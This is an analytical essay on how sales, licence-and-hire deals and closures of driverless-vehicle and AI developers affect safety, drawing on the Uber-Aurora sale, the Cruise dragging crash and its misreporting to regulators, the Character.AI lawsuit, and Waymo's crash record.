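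A buyer would have had trouble assessing the unit's safety for itself before the deal. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reports that Ensar Becic, who managed the NTSB's project, told a conference that investigators kept asking how to tell whether a developer's precautions were adequate when there were no standards to compare them with. Aurora (2020) praised the unit's "strong safety culture" when it announced the purchase, but this is limited evidence because buyers rarely criticize a company they have just bought.

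#### What Aurora put off

Uber wanted driverless cars to carry its passengers around cities. Aurora decided to launch trucks first and passenger cars later, although it said it would keep working on cars and promised Uber that Aurora's vehicles would eventually join Uber's network. Aurora had already been testing for long-distance trucking before the deal, so the unit it bought was joining an existing plan.

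The delay postponed driverless operation on city streets with pedestrians, the setting of the Tempe crash. Aurora's reasons were mainly commercial, since it thought highway trucking was the quickest route to a large market. The choice also replaced one danger with another, because a truck at highway speed meets fewer pedestrians but does far more damage when it hits something. Aurora launched its driverless trucks in 2025, more than a year after the date it had given investors, and also missed its date for ride hailing.

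### Evidence from nuclear and polluting plants

One sale cannot show whether a change of owner usually makes a dangerous business safer, but two studies cover many sales in other industries. Both compare plants' performance before and after a sale with the performance of other plants over the same years, which removes the effect of industry-wide trends.

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting the price of electricity, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. Most utilities had owned only one or two reactors. After the sales, three companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. Reactors also ran about 10 percent more efficiently, mainly because they shut down less often and for shorter periods.

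Some policymakers worried that the new owners of nuclear reactors would neglect safety to increase profits. Others, according to Hausman's 2011 draft, thought these companies would run the reactors better and try hard to avoid costly shutdowns. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with several safety measures, including fires and workers' radiation exposure, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman is more guarded in a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concluding only that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

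This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Under the old system, regulators set prices that largely covered a utility's costs, so a shutdown lost it less money. After the sale, an incident that closed the reactor cost the owner a great deal of revenue. But the sales, the new pricing and the consolidation happened at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also measured fairly common problems, and meltdowns are too rare for a few years of data to show whether they became less likely. And the federal nuclear regulator kept inspectors at the reactors both before and after the sales.

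Polluting factories did not improve in the same way after being sold. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines 888 sales of American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. Plants above a certain size must tell the government how much of each toxic chemical they release, so the researchers could track pollution after a sale. Pollution at the sold plants changed no more than at plants that kept the same owner. The buyers made no greater effort to reduce pollution, and the sellers did not become cleaner at the plants they kept.

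Duchin and colleagues found that companies were nearly twice as likely to sell a polluting plant after an embarrassing environmental incident. The buyers tended to face less scrutiny. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private companies, and less likely to have an environmental rating. Many already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it, so the seller could keep using what the plant made. After the sale, the sellers talked more about their environmental policies on calls with investors, earned better ratings and faced fewer enforcement actions.

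Duchin and colleagues found no evidence that sellers were passing dangerous plants to owners too poor to pay for the damage, as Shavell's argument about judgment-proof companies might suggest. The buyers were on average less likely to default than the sellers. After the sales, the plants operated as before and became no dirtier. The sales mostly improved the sellers' reputations.

The two studies are compatible if owners respond to harm that costs them money. A nuclear incident stops production, but a factory can release toxic chemicals for years without losing a customer. A power station or factory stays where it is after a sale, and most of its workers probably do too. A software unit developing driverless cars or AI can lose half its engineers in a few months, so these studies may understate how hard it is to preserve a unit's knowledge.

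#### Which buyer Aurora resembles

The structure of Uber's deal resembles that of a factory sale. Uber, a listed company with a famous brand, passed a unit with a bad history to a private company that few people had heard of. Uber kept a large stake, a board seat and a promise of access to the technology. The timing fits less well, because Uber sold 33 months after the crash, when it had already made its reforms and its investors were complaining about the cost. A company that only wanted to get rid of an embarrassment would probably have sold sooner.

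Aurora's incentives were closer to those of the nuclear companies. Driverless vehicles were its only business, so another fatal crash could have ruined it, whereas Uber survived the first one. But Aurora had much less money than Uber to compensate victims. It also had no driverless service yet, so stopping its test vehicles meant losing time but no sales.

Aurora also lacked the close supervision that the nuclear companies had. The NTSB noted in 2019 that the federal government had no safety standards for automated driving and did not evaluate the safety reports that developers chose to submit. Aurora had strong reasons of its own to avoid a serious crash, but outsiders had few ways to check how well it was doing so. The sale preserved more of Uber's safety work than a sceptic might have expected, and much of that seems to have depended on Beuse and others agreeing to move.

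### Licence-and-hire deals in AI

The table gives four licence-and-hire deals between AI start-ups and large technology companies. The payments come from press reports.

| Start-up and buyer | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | A company that now sells AI to businesses |
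| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and most of the staff | A much smaller company |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot service and its users |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, another founder and about 40 staff | The coding product and about 250 staff, whom Cognition took on days later |

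These deals reverse part of the pattern at Aurora. The buyer gets the engineers and permission to use the technology, but the start-up keeps its customers, its public promises and usually its liabilities. In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft had in effect merged with Inflection by hiring its core team, with their know-how, and licensing its technology. The regulator then approved the deal. Its decision concerned competition and did not make Microsoft responsible for Inflection's safety commitments.

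Inflection had made more safety commitments than the other three. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that promised the White House, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left, it also signed the Seoul AI summit commitments, promising to publish a frontier safety policy by February 2025. In March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with such policies, and Inflection was not among them. The missing policy may have done little harm, because by then the people who could build the most capable models were at Microsoft, and Inflection had turned to business customers and stopped competing to build such models.

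Microsoft made the same promises as Inflection to the White House and in Seoul, so the engineers it hired from Inflection moved to a company that also had safety commitments. So did the engineers who joined Amazon and Google. But each buyer wrote its own rules. Google published a frontier safety policy three months before its deal with Character.AI, while Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in February 2025, after hiring staff from Inflection and Adept respectively. In their usual form, these deals would not require a buyer to adopt a start-up's stricter rules.

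There appears to be no public account of where safety staff went at Inflection, Adept or Windsurf. The companies' announcements named founders and sometimes described the researchers who would join them. Some of these start-ups may have had few people who worked only on safety, and Adept and Windsurf also seem to have published no frontier safety policy that the deals could have disrupted. Within weeks of the Windsurf deal, Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, laid off about 30 of Windsurf's remaining staff and offered the rest money to leave.

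More is known about Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024, two months after the Google deal, it said it had recently hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. It also stopped training its own large models and relied more on models that other companies had published. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. So the company became more cautious in some ways after its founders moved to Google, but lawsuits and public criticism over harm to children are a more likely reason than the deal.

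Aurora took on engineers together with the safety chief whose job was to supervise them, whereas the AI buyers mainly wanted people who could build models. Comparing the cases is an inference from one industry to another, but it suggests asking of any such deal whether the person who could delay a launch at the start-up has the same power at the buyer. Inflection's former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, gained power when he became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, but a junior safety researcher who moves to a company with tens of thousands of employees may lose almost all of theirs.

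### Claims against Google over Character.AI

A lawsuit over Character.AI has tested what happens to liabilities in a licence-and-hire deal. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. Setzer died six months before Google's deal, so Garcia needed grounds for holding Google responsible for events at a separate company.

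Garcia relied largely on the earlier history. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot at Google and left in 2021, reportedly after Google declined to release it because of safety concerns. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's product grew out of this work, that Google supplied its computing infrastructure, and that Google knew of the dangers. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the product.

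In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the claims against Google. The case could proceed on the theories that Google had supplied part of a defective product and had knowingly helped Character.AI cause harm. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. In January 2026 Google, Character.AI and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states. They did not disclose the terms.

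Google faced the claims mainly because of what it had allegedly done before the deal. No court decided whether licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its founders is enough to make a buyer liable for what the start-up did earlier. A buyer with no earlier connection to the product might well have avoided the lawsuit. Garcia had sued the founders personally, so they could not get out of the case just by changing employers.

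These deals could also leave less money for victims. Suppose a start-up worth $3 billion faces $1 billion in possible claims. If a large company buys it outright, the buyer takes on the claims and can afford to settle them. If the large company instead pays a licence fee of $2.7 billion, and the start-up passes all of it to its shareholders, only about $300 million may remain for the victims. Courts can sometimes recover payments that leave a company unable to meet its debts, but this is slow and uncertain. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $30 million to waive any legal claims over the hiring. Such a waiver protects the buyer from claims by the start-up, but not from claims by anyone the start-up's product has hurt.

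Buyers in ordinary acquisitions often hold back part of the price for a year or more in case hidden liabilities appear. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer could likewise hold back part of the fee, and for longer if the product might cause harm that takes years to emerge. The start-up's investors would then still have money at stake.

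## What is lost and who moves when a unit is closed

A backer that wants to stop funding a developer may close it if nobody else will take over the funding, or if the backer would rather keep the engineers for other work. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, and GM ended Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Argo had a reputation for care and had caused no publicly known serious accident, while a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street 14 months before GM withdrew.

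### Why Argo's owners left

Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's self-driving car, and Peter Rander, who came from Uber's self-driving unit, founded Argo in late 2016. Ford backed it from 2017 and Volkswagen from 2020. By 2022 each company owned about 39 percent.

Ford's stated reasons were financial. Naughton and Raymunt (2022) report in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* that Ford expected to wait more than five years for a return and spend billions more. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, added that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself, so it could presumably buy it later. Ford could much sooner sell driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but usually need a human ready to take over. According to Autocar, Ford planned to hire Argo's engineers to work on these systems. Farley still believed in driverless vehicles, as Wessling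 (2022) makes clear in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*, but he was unwilling to keep paying for them.

There is less evidence that the two owners disagreed. Naughton and Raymunt's sources said that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave too, which sounds more like one owner following the other than a quarrel. The owners' plans did differ somewhat, as Volkswagen still wanted a driverless ride service in Hamburg by 2025 and said it would use another partner. Both chief executives who had arranged the joint investment had also left by then, and their successors may have cared less about it.

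Argo looked for other investors and found none. It had considered going public eighteen months earlier, but Aurora's share price had since fallen about 80 percent in a year.

### How careful Argo was

Argo's reputation rests mostly on its own policies. In 2021 Argo and the League of American Bicyclists, a campaigning group, published guidelines asking developers to recognise cyclists as a separate class of road user and to make vehicles slow down when a cyclist's next move was uncertain. Argo also said that an outside inspection company had assessed how it trained its test operators. In 2022 it set up a council of outside safety advisers, including a former NTSB chairman. Uber's unit had nothing comparable before the Tempe crash.

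This is reasonable evidence of intent, but there seem to be no public figures showing that Argo's cars gave cyclists more room than other developers' cars did. Its clean record is also weak evidence, because Argo began driving without a human operator only in May 2022, five months before it closed, and a much less careful company could have kept a clean record for that long by luck.

Neither owner cited safety as a reason for leaving. Argo's attention to safety did not secure its funding, but it may not have contributed to the loss of funding either, unless it delayed the launch.

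### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge the public for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. A week later, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise kept planning launches in other cities.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a traffic light. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, gives this sequence:

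1. The light turned green. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side against the signal. The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles an hour as she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time.
2. Oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour, and its driver fled. The robotaxi had been tracking both of them, but its software could not anticipate a collision between other road users.
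3. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software lost track of her and took about half a second to order hard braking. The car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, having slowed by only 0.5.
4. The car stopped with her underneath. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull out of traffic. It set off again almost at once, without waiting for the remote operators it had contacted.
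5. The car reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged her 20 feet. It stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

She survived with severe injuries. According to Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that a map error had contributed by keeping the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over.

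Koopman argues that the Cruise robotaxi might have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had slowed while she was in the crosswalk. Waiting for a remote operator would have prevented the dragging, and a safety driver probably would have too. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over quickly because people complained about its stalled cars blocking streets. If so, pressure from the city influenced the design more than pressure from investors did.

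### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi fares (Cruise, 2024).

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew by the time the briefings began that morning. A lawyer preparing for one briefing called the movement the "biggest issue". But Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions, and the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video.

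| Audience | What it learned about the dragging |
|---|---|
| Journalists | Cruise told them that the car had stopped immediately, and showed a video that ended before the dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Nothing at the meeting on October 3; it received the full video that afternoon, but two written reports left the dragging out |
| DMV | Cruise did not mention it on October 3, and the two sides dispute whether the video showed it; the DMV received the full video on October 13 |
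| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They noticed it in the video on October 3 and asked about it |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing in a phone call on October 3; it received the full video on October 19 |

Only the city officials saw the video without interruptions, and they had no power over robotaxis. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

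Cruise had a commercial reason to avoid awkward questions, because the DMV's director was due at its offices that morning to discuss expanding the fleet. Its executives were also preoccupied with headlines that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Around midday, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused, citing the cars' overall record. The pedestrian injury was Cruise's first in more than five million miles, but that record was a poor reason to keep driving with a dangerous fault the engineers had just identified.

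The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators at Cruise, but found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead them. A paralegal had written the reports to NHTSA with little supervision. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, after GM urged it to, so at that point GM's backing made Cruise more open.

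The review has serious limits. Quinn Emanuel was working for both GM and Cruise, and it interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Layoffs also left the investigators without some witnesses. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023. Quinn Emanuel learned only afterwards of two remote operators who had described the crash in an earlier internal review, one of whom had seen the car pulling over. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also failed to interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after losing their jobs. These people might have helped show how early Cruise could have known of the dragging. Koopman's longer analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), concludes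 that the remote team seemed to know of it almost immediately.

Federal prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid $500,000 and ran a safety compliance programme. The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, because the charge concerned a written report, while the review's finding about intent, as Cruise summarised it, concerned the spoken briefings. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. But Quinn Emanuel's clients stood to gain from its more generous reading, so the admission probably deserves more weight.

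The fines were small compared with Cruise's losses. Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, and California's commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. With the criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million. Cruise had lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, TFLcar reports, so the fines equaled less than seven hours of losses at that rate. It also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than any of these payments because it stopped the driverless service in San Francisco.

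### GM's withdrawal

GM had largely let Cruise run itself before the crash. Afterwards, GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, according to Fortune (2024). AP (2024) reports that Cruise cut more than 900 of its 3,800 jobs. Cruise also created a chief safety officer post, and in 2024 it resumed driving with human operators on board.

On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and merge Cruise's technical staff with its own. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Rivard (2024), in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*, puts the total spent on Cruise since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Mathews (2024) reports in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* that GM expected to save $1 billion a year.

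### Whether impatience causes crashes or crashes cause impatience

Finding impatient investors and poor safety in the same company does not show which caused the other, because investors' impatience may make a developer careless, but a crash may also make investors impatient.

The crash clearly affected Cruise's funding. After funding Cruise for seven years, GM announced spending cuts within weeks of the crash. The crash probably also added to the competitive pressure that GM later complained about, since Cruise had no driverless service while Waymo was expanding. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, so some investors were still willing to wait for robotaxis.

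But Ford had given much the same reasons for leaving Argo, which had not had a crash like Cruise's. GM might have left Cruise anyway, and the crash may only have affected the timing. GM stayed with Cruise for almost nine years, compared with less than six for Ford at Argo.

The effect at Uber was less direct. Its unit still attracted new investors the year after the Tempe crash, and Uber later sold it mainly because of its cost. But the crash had left the unit doing little driving, which must have made the cost harder to justify.

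It is much harder to show that impatience contributed to Cruise's crash. GM had told shareholders in 2021 that Cruise might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise was expanding quickly. SoftBank's conditional payment was no longer on offer, so any remaining investor pressure would have come mainly from GM. Quinn Emanuel's report leaves out the discussions that could reveal such pressure.

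There is better evidence at Uber of pressure before the crash, including the unit's decision to remove the second operator because it wanted more test vehicles. Together, the two cases suggest a cycle in which pressure to show progress weakens safeguards, leading to a crash that makes backers less willing to wait. But there isn't good evidence of the whole cycle at any single company.

Immature technology could also explain both problems. Software that confuses a frontal collision with a side impact is likely to cause accidents and to take longer than promised to make money, no matter how patient its investors are.

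To separate these explanations, researchers would need changes in funding that had nothing to do with safety, like the tax holiday that Cohn and Wardlaw studied. Argo is the closest case, because Ford left for reasons unrelated to any crash. But Argo then closed, so nobody could observe how a loss of funding changed its behaviour.

### Where the people and technology went

Argo had more than 2,000 workers in July 2022. In March 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, with about 550 of them to develop hands-free driving. Salesky, Rander and a colleague founded Stack AV, a SoftBank-backed driverless truck company that reportedly had about 150 employees when it launched publicly that September. Even if all 150 came from Argo, the two companies employed only about a third of Argo's former workforce. Others went to rival developers or to Volkswagen, which turned to the supplier Mobileye for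 the driving system in its vans. There appears to be no public count of either group.

Cruise had nearly 2,300 employees at the end of 2024. It cut half of them in February 2025, according to NBC New York, and the rest were to work on GM's own vehicles. Transport Topics' *GM’s Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters* lists the chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, among those leaving, about a year after Cruise filled the new post. Vogt had already started a company making household robots. In October 2025, GM said it would use Cruise's technology in a car due in 2028 that would let drivers look away from the road on highways.

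Ford and GM both moved engineers from robotaxis to driver assistance. This postpones the problem of driving among pedestrians with nobody at the wheel, but most driver assistance still depends on an attentive human, the safeguard that failed in Tempe. It also operates on a much larger scale. GM's hands-free system, Super Cruise, was covering more than 10 million miles a month in late 2024, about twice what Cruise's cars had driven in total before the crash. NHTSA began investigating Ford's equivalent in 2024 after two fatal crashes. Closing a robotaxi unit therefore does not necessarily put its technology to a safer use, though this evidence doesn't show that driver assistance is more dangerous than robotaxis.

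### What a sale can preserve

The table compares Uber's unit, which continued under a new owner, with Argo and Cruise.

| | Uber's unit | Argo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Many of about 1,200 moved to Aurora together | About 550 of more than 2,000 joined Latitude; the rest scattered | About half of 2,300 kept their jobs |
| Safety leadership | The head of safety took the same role at Aurora | No public account | The chief safety officer left |
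| Driverless work | Continued, with trucks first | Ended, though the founders started again with trucks | Robotaxi work ended |
| Public record | NTSB report and the unit's safety case framework | Cyclist guidelines and research data | Quinn Emanuel's report, a redacted engineering analysis and regulators' orders |

Closing a unit mainly destroys its working arrangements. Argo's engineers could take their knowledge to Latitude or Stack AV, but they could not take the advisory council or a manager's authority to delay a launch. A sale can also end these arrangements, although Uber's safety staff at least had a driverless programme to supervise at Aurora.

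When a unit closes, its data is easier to preserve than the ability to use it. Argo had released Argoverse, a large collection of sensor recordings, maps and traffic scenarios that researchers can still use for non-commercial work. Argo's remaining technology went to its owners, and Cruise's stayed with GM. But recordings become less useful when a new team uses different sensors or does not know why the old team chose particular tests.

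Crash reports that developers filed with NHTSA remain available after a unit closes. But the public never gets most internal records of near misses, rejected designs and known hazards. The owner can keep those records, but it has little reason to study them once it has left the business.

Some legal duties can outlast a developer. NHTSA's consent order required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures, normally for two years. The order also bound any successor, so GM could not avoid it just by absorbing Cruise. But without robotaxis, NHTSA had much less driving to monitor.

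### What rivals and regulators learned

The investigations gave other developers detailed warnings with little effort on their part. Koopman advised them to plan for pedestrians whom the software has stopped tracking, and to keep a car still after an injury until a human has checked it. Koopman also recommended rehearsing the emergency response, including the call to the emergency services, which neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have made. After a serious crash, a company should stop driving while it investigates, and tell regulators what happened without waiting to be asked. Rivals rarely publish changes to their software, so it is hard to know how many followed this advice.

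The Tempe investigation gives reason to doubt that other developers learn from published findings. In 2019 the NTSB explained how Uber's software kept discarding the record of Elaine Herzberg's path. Four years later, Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian and then drove as if she were not there. The faults were different, but other developers could have learned from the Uber case that a person may still be present after the software stops recognising one.

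After the crash, the DMV asked for much more information. It would not consider restoring Cruise's permits until the company explained the cause, showed that it had tested its changes and said why it had not shared complete information at first. These demands resemble parts of a safety case, although the DMV made them only after someone had been hurt. In 2025, NHTSA loosened federal reporting rules by giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes.

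Investigators also study failures far more often than successes. There are detailed public accounts of how Cruise mishandled the events of one night, but none of how Argo trained its operators or decided that a car was ready to drive alone. An owner closing a careful developer could publish its safety case, test methods and list of known hazards. Ford and Volkswagen might have worried about lawsuits or helping competitors, but the information was worth less to them once they had given up on robotaxis.

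The same loss could occur if a frontier AI developer closed, though this is an inference from vehicle cases. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the state may never learn of safeguards that failed without causing serious harm. An investor could make its funding conditional on the developer depositing records of these failures with an independent body, so that they remain available if the investor later withdraws.

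## The safety records of the driverless vehicle companies that remained

After Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, Waymo ran the only large robotaxi service in the United States. Tesla, Zoox and Aurora have since started much smaller driverless services. Whether the exits left more cautious companies running the technology therefore depends mainly on how Waymo behaves, and partly on how quickly the others grow.

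### Who remains and who pays

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It drove more than 90 million of them in the first half of 2026, judging by the total for the end of 2025 in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Its cars gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By September 2026 they were giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

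In the table, Waymo's fleet size comes from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Tesla's from NHTSA (2026), and Aurora's mileage from Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). The other entries come from company announcements.

| Company | Who pays | How long they have waited | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet, joined by outside investors in 2020 | Since 2009 | About 4,000 cars, October 2026 |
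| Tesla | Its car business and public shareholders | Since 2016, when it first said its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves | About 1,000 robotaxis, October 2026 |
| Zoox | Amazon | Since 2020 | Free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, late 2025 |
| Aurora (trucks) | Public shareholders | Since 2021 | 440,000 driverless miles, June 2026 |
| Baidu | Its search and advertising business | Since 2013 | About 250,000 driverless rides a week, October 2025 |
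| Pony.ai | Venture funds and Toyota, then public shareholders | Since 2016 | More than 1,000 cars, end of 2025 |

Alphabet is no longer Waymo's only funder. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and Stumpf reports that it arranged another $5 billion of debt in September. Waymo now depends less on Alphabet's patience, but more investors are waiting for a return.

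### Waymo's crash record

Waymo divides the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA by its driverless miles. It compares this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

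| Outcome | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 crashes | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |

These numbers cover everyone hurt in a crash, including people outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. The result has also been stable. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the latest reduction would still be about 74 percent.

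The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents where the automation was off, then read each narrative to decide whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

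The gap varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo's page shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things over different years, and part of the difference between them probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for busier streets. Anyone quoting a single percentage for Waymo's safety should say which crashes it covers.

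#### Weak points in the comparison

Crashes of driverless cars injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless cars that crashed were empty, and Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, someone was hurt in 66 percent of those involving human drivers, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars, and 44 percent of those involving driverless cars with a passenger aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about two-fifths of the gap in injuries per crash. Waymo replies, convincingly it seems, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which they deploy have fallen about as much as injuries.

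The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent car models driven by people. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. No study compares Waymo's crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how far such drivers travel.

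The companies also write the crash narratives. Jang used a language model to identify from these narratives which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang thinks the companies' framing influenced the model. At least 20 of 112 narratives did not mention that an airbag had deployed. Studies that rely on narratives may therefore miss some of the automated vehicles' mistakes.

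There is even less evidence on deaths. Waymo has driven about 270 million miles. If nobody had died, that would have been enough to show that its cars do no worse than American drivers. But people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding human driver caused a pile-up in which a man died and an empty Waymo was hit. Waymo concedes that it has not driven enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped.

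Even with these reservations, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. Two kinds of source support this conclusion. One is an organisation that gains nothing from favourable findings about Waymo, though it had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

### Waymo's conduct around schools

Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported about 20 similar violations since the start of the school year.

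Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded several more violations afterwards. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while buses were loading and unloading children, and Waymo refused. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. No child was hurt, but the clearest evidence against Waymo's reputation for caution is that it kept driving at those hours with a fault it had tried and failed to fix, when a pause of a few hours a day would have cost it little.

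On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. It also said it called the emergency services, kept the car at the scene until the police released it, and told NHTSA the same day.

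That was much better than Cruise's conduct in October 2023. The comparison with a human driver is less reassuring because it covers only what happened after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a school while children were arriving. Koopman made a similar criticism of the Cruise car.

Another weakness of driverless cars is that, unlike individual human drivers, a whole fleet can make the same mistake at once. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote confirmation, and the company suspended its service that evening.

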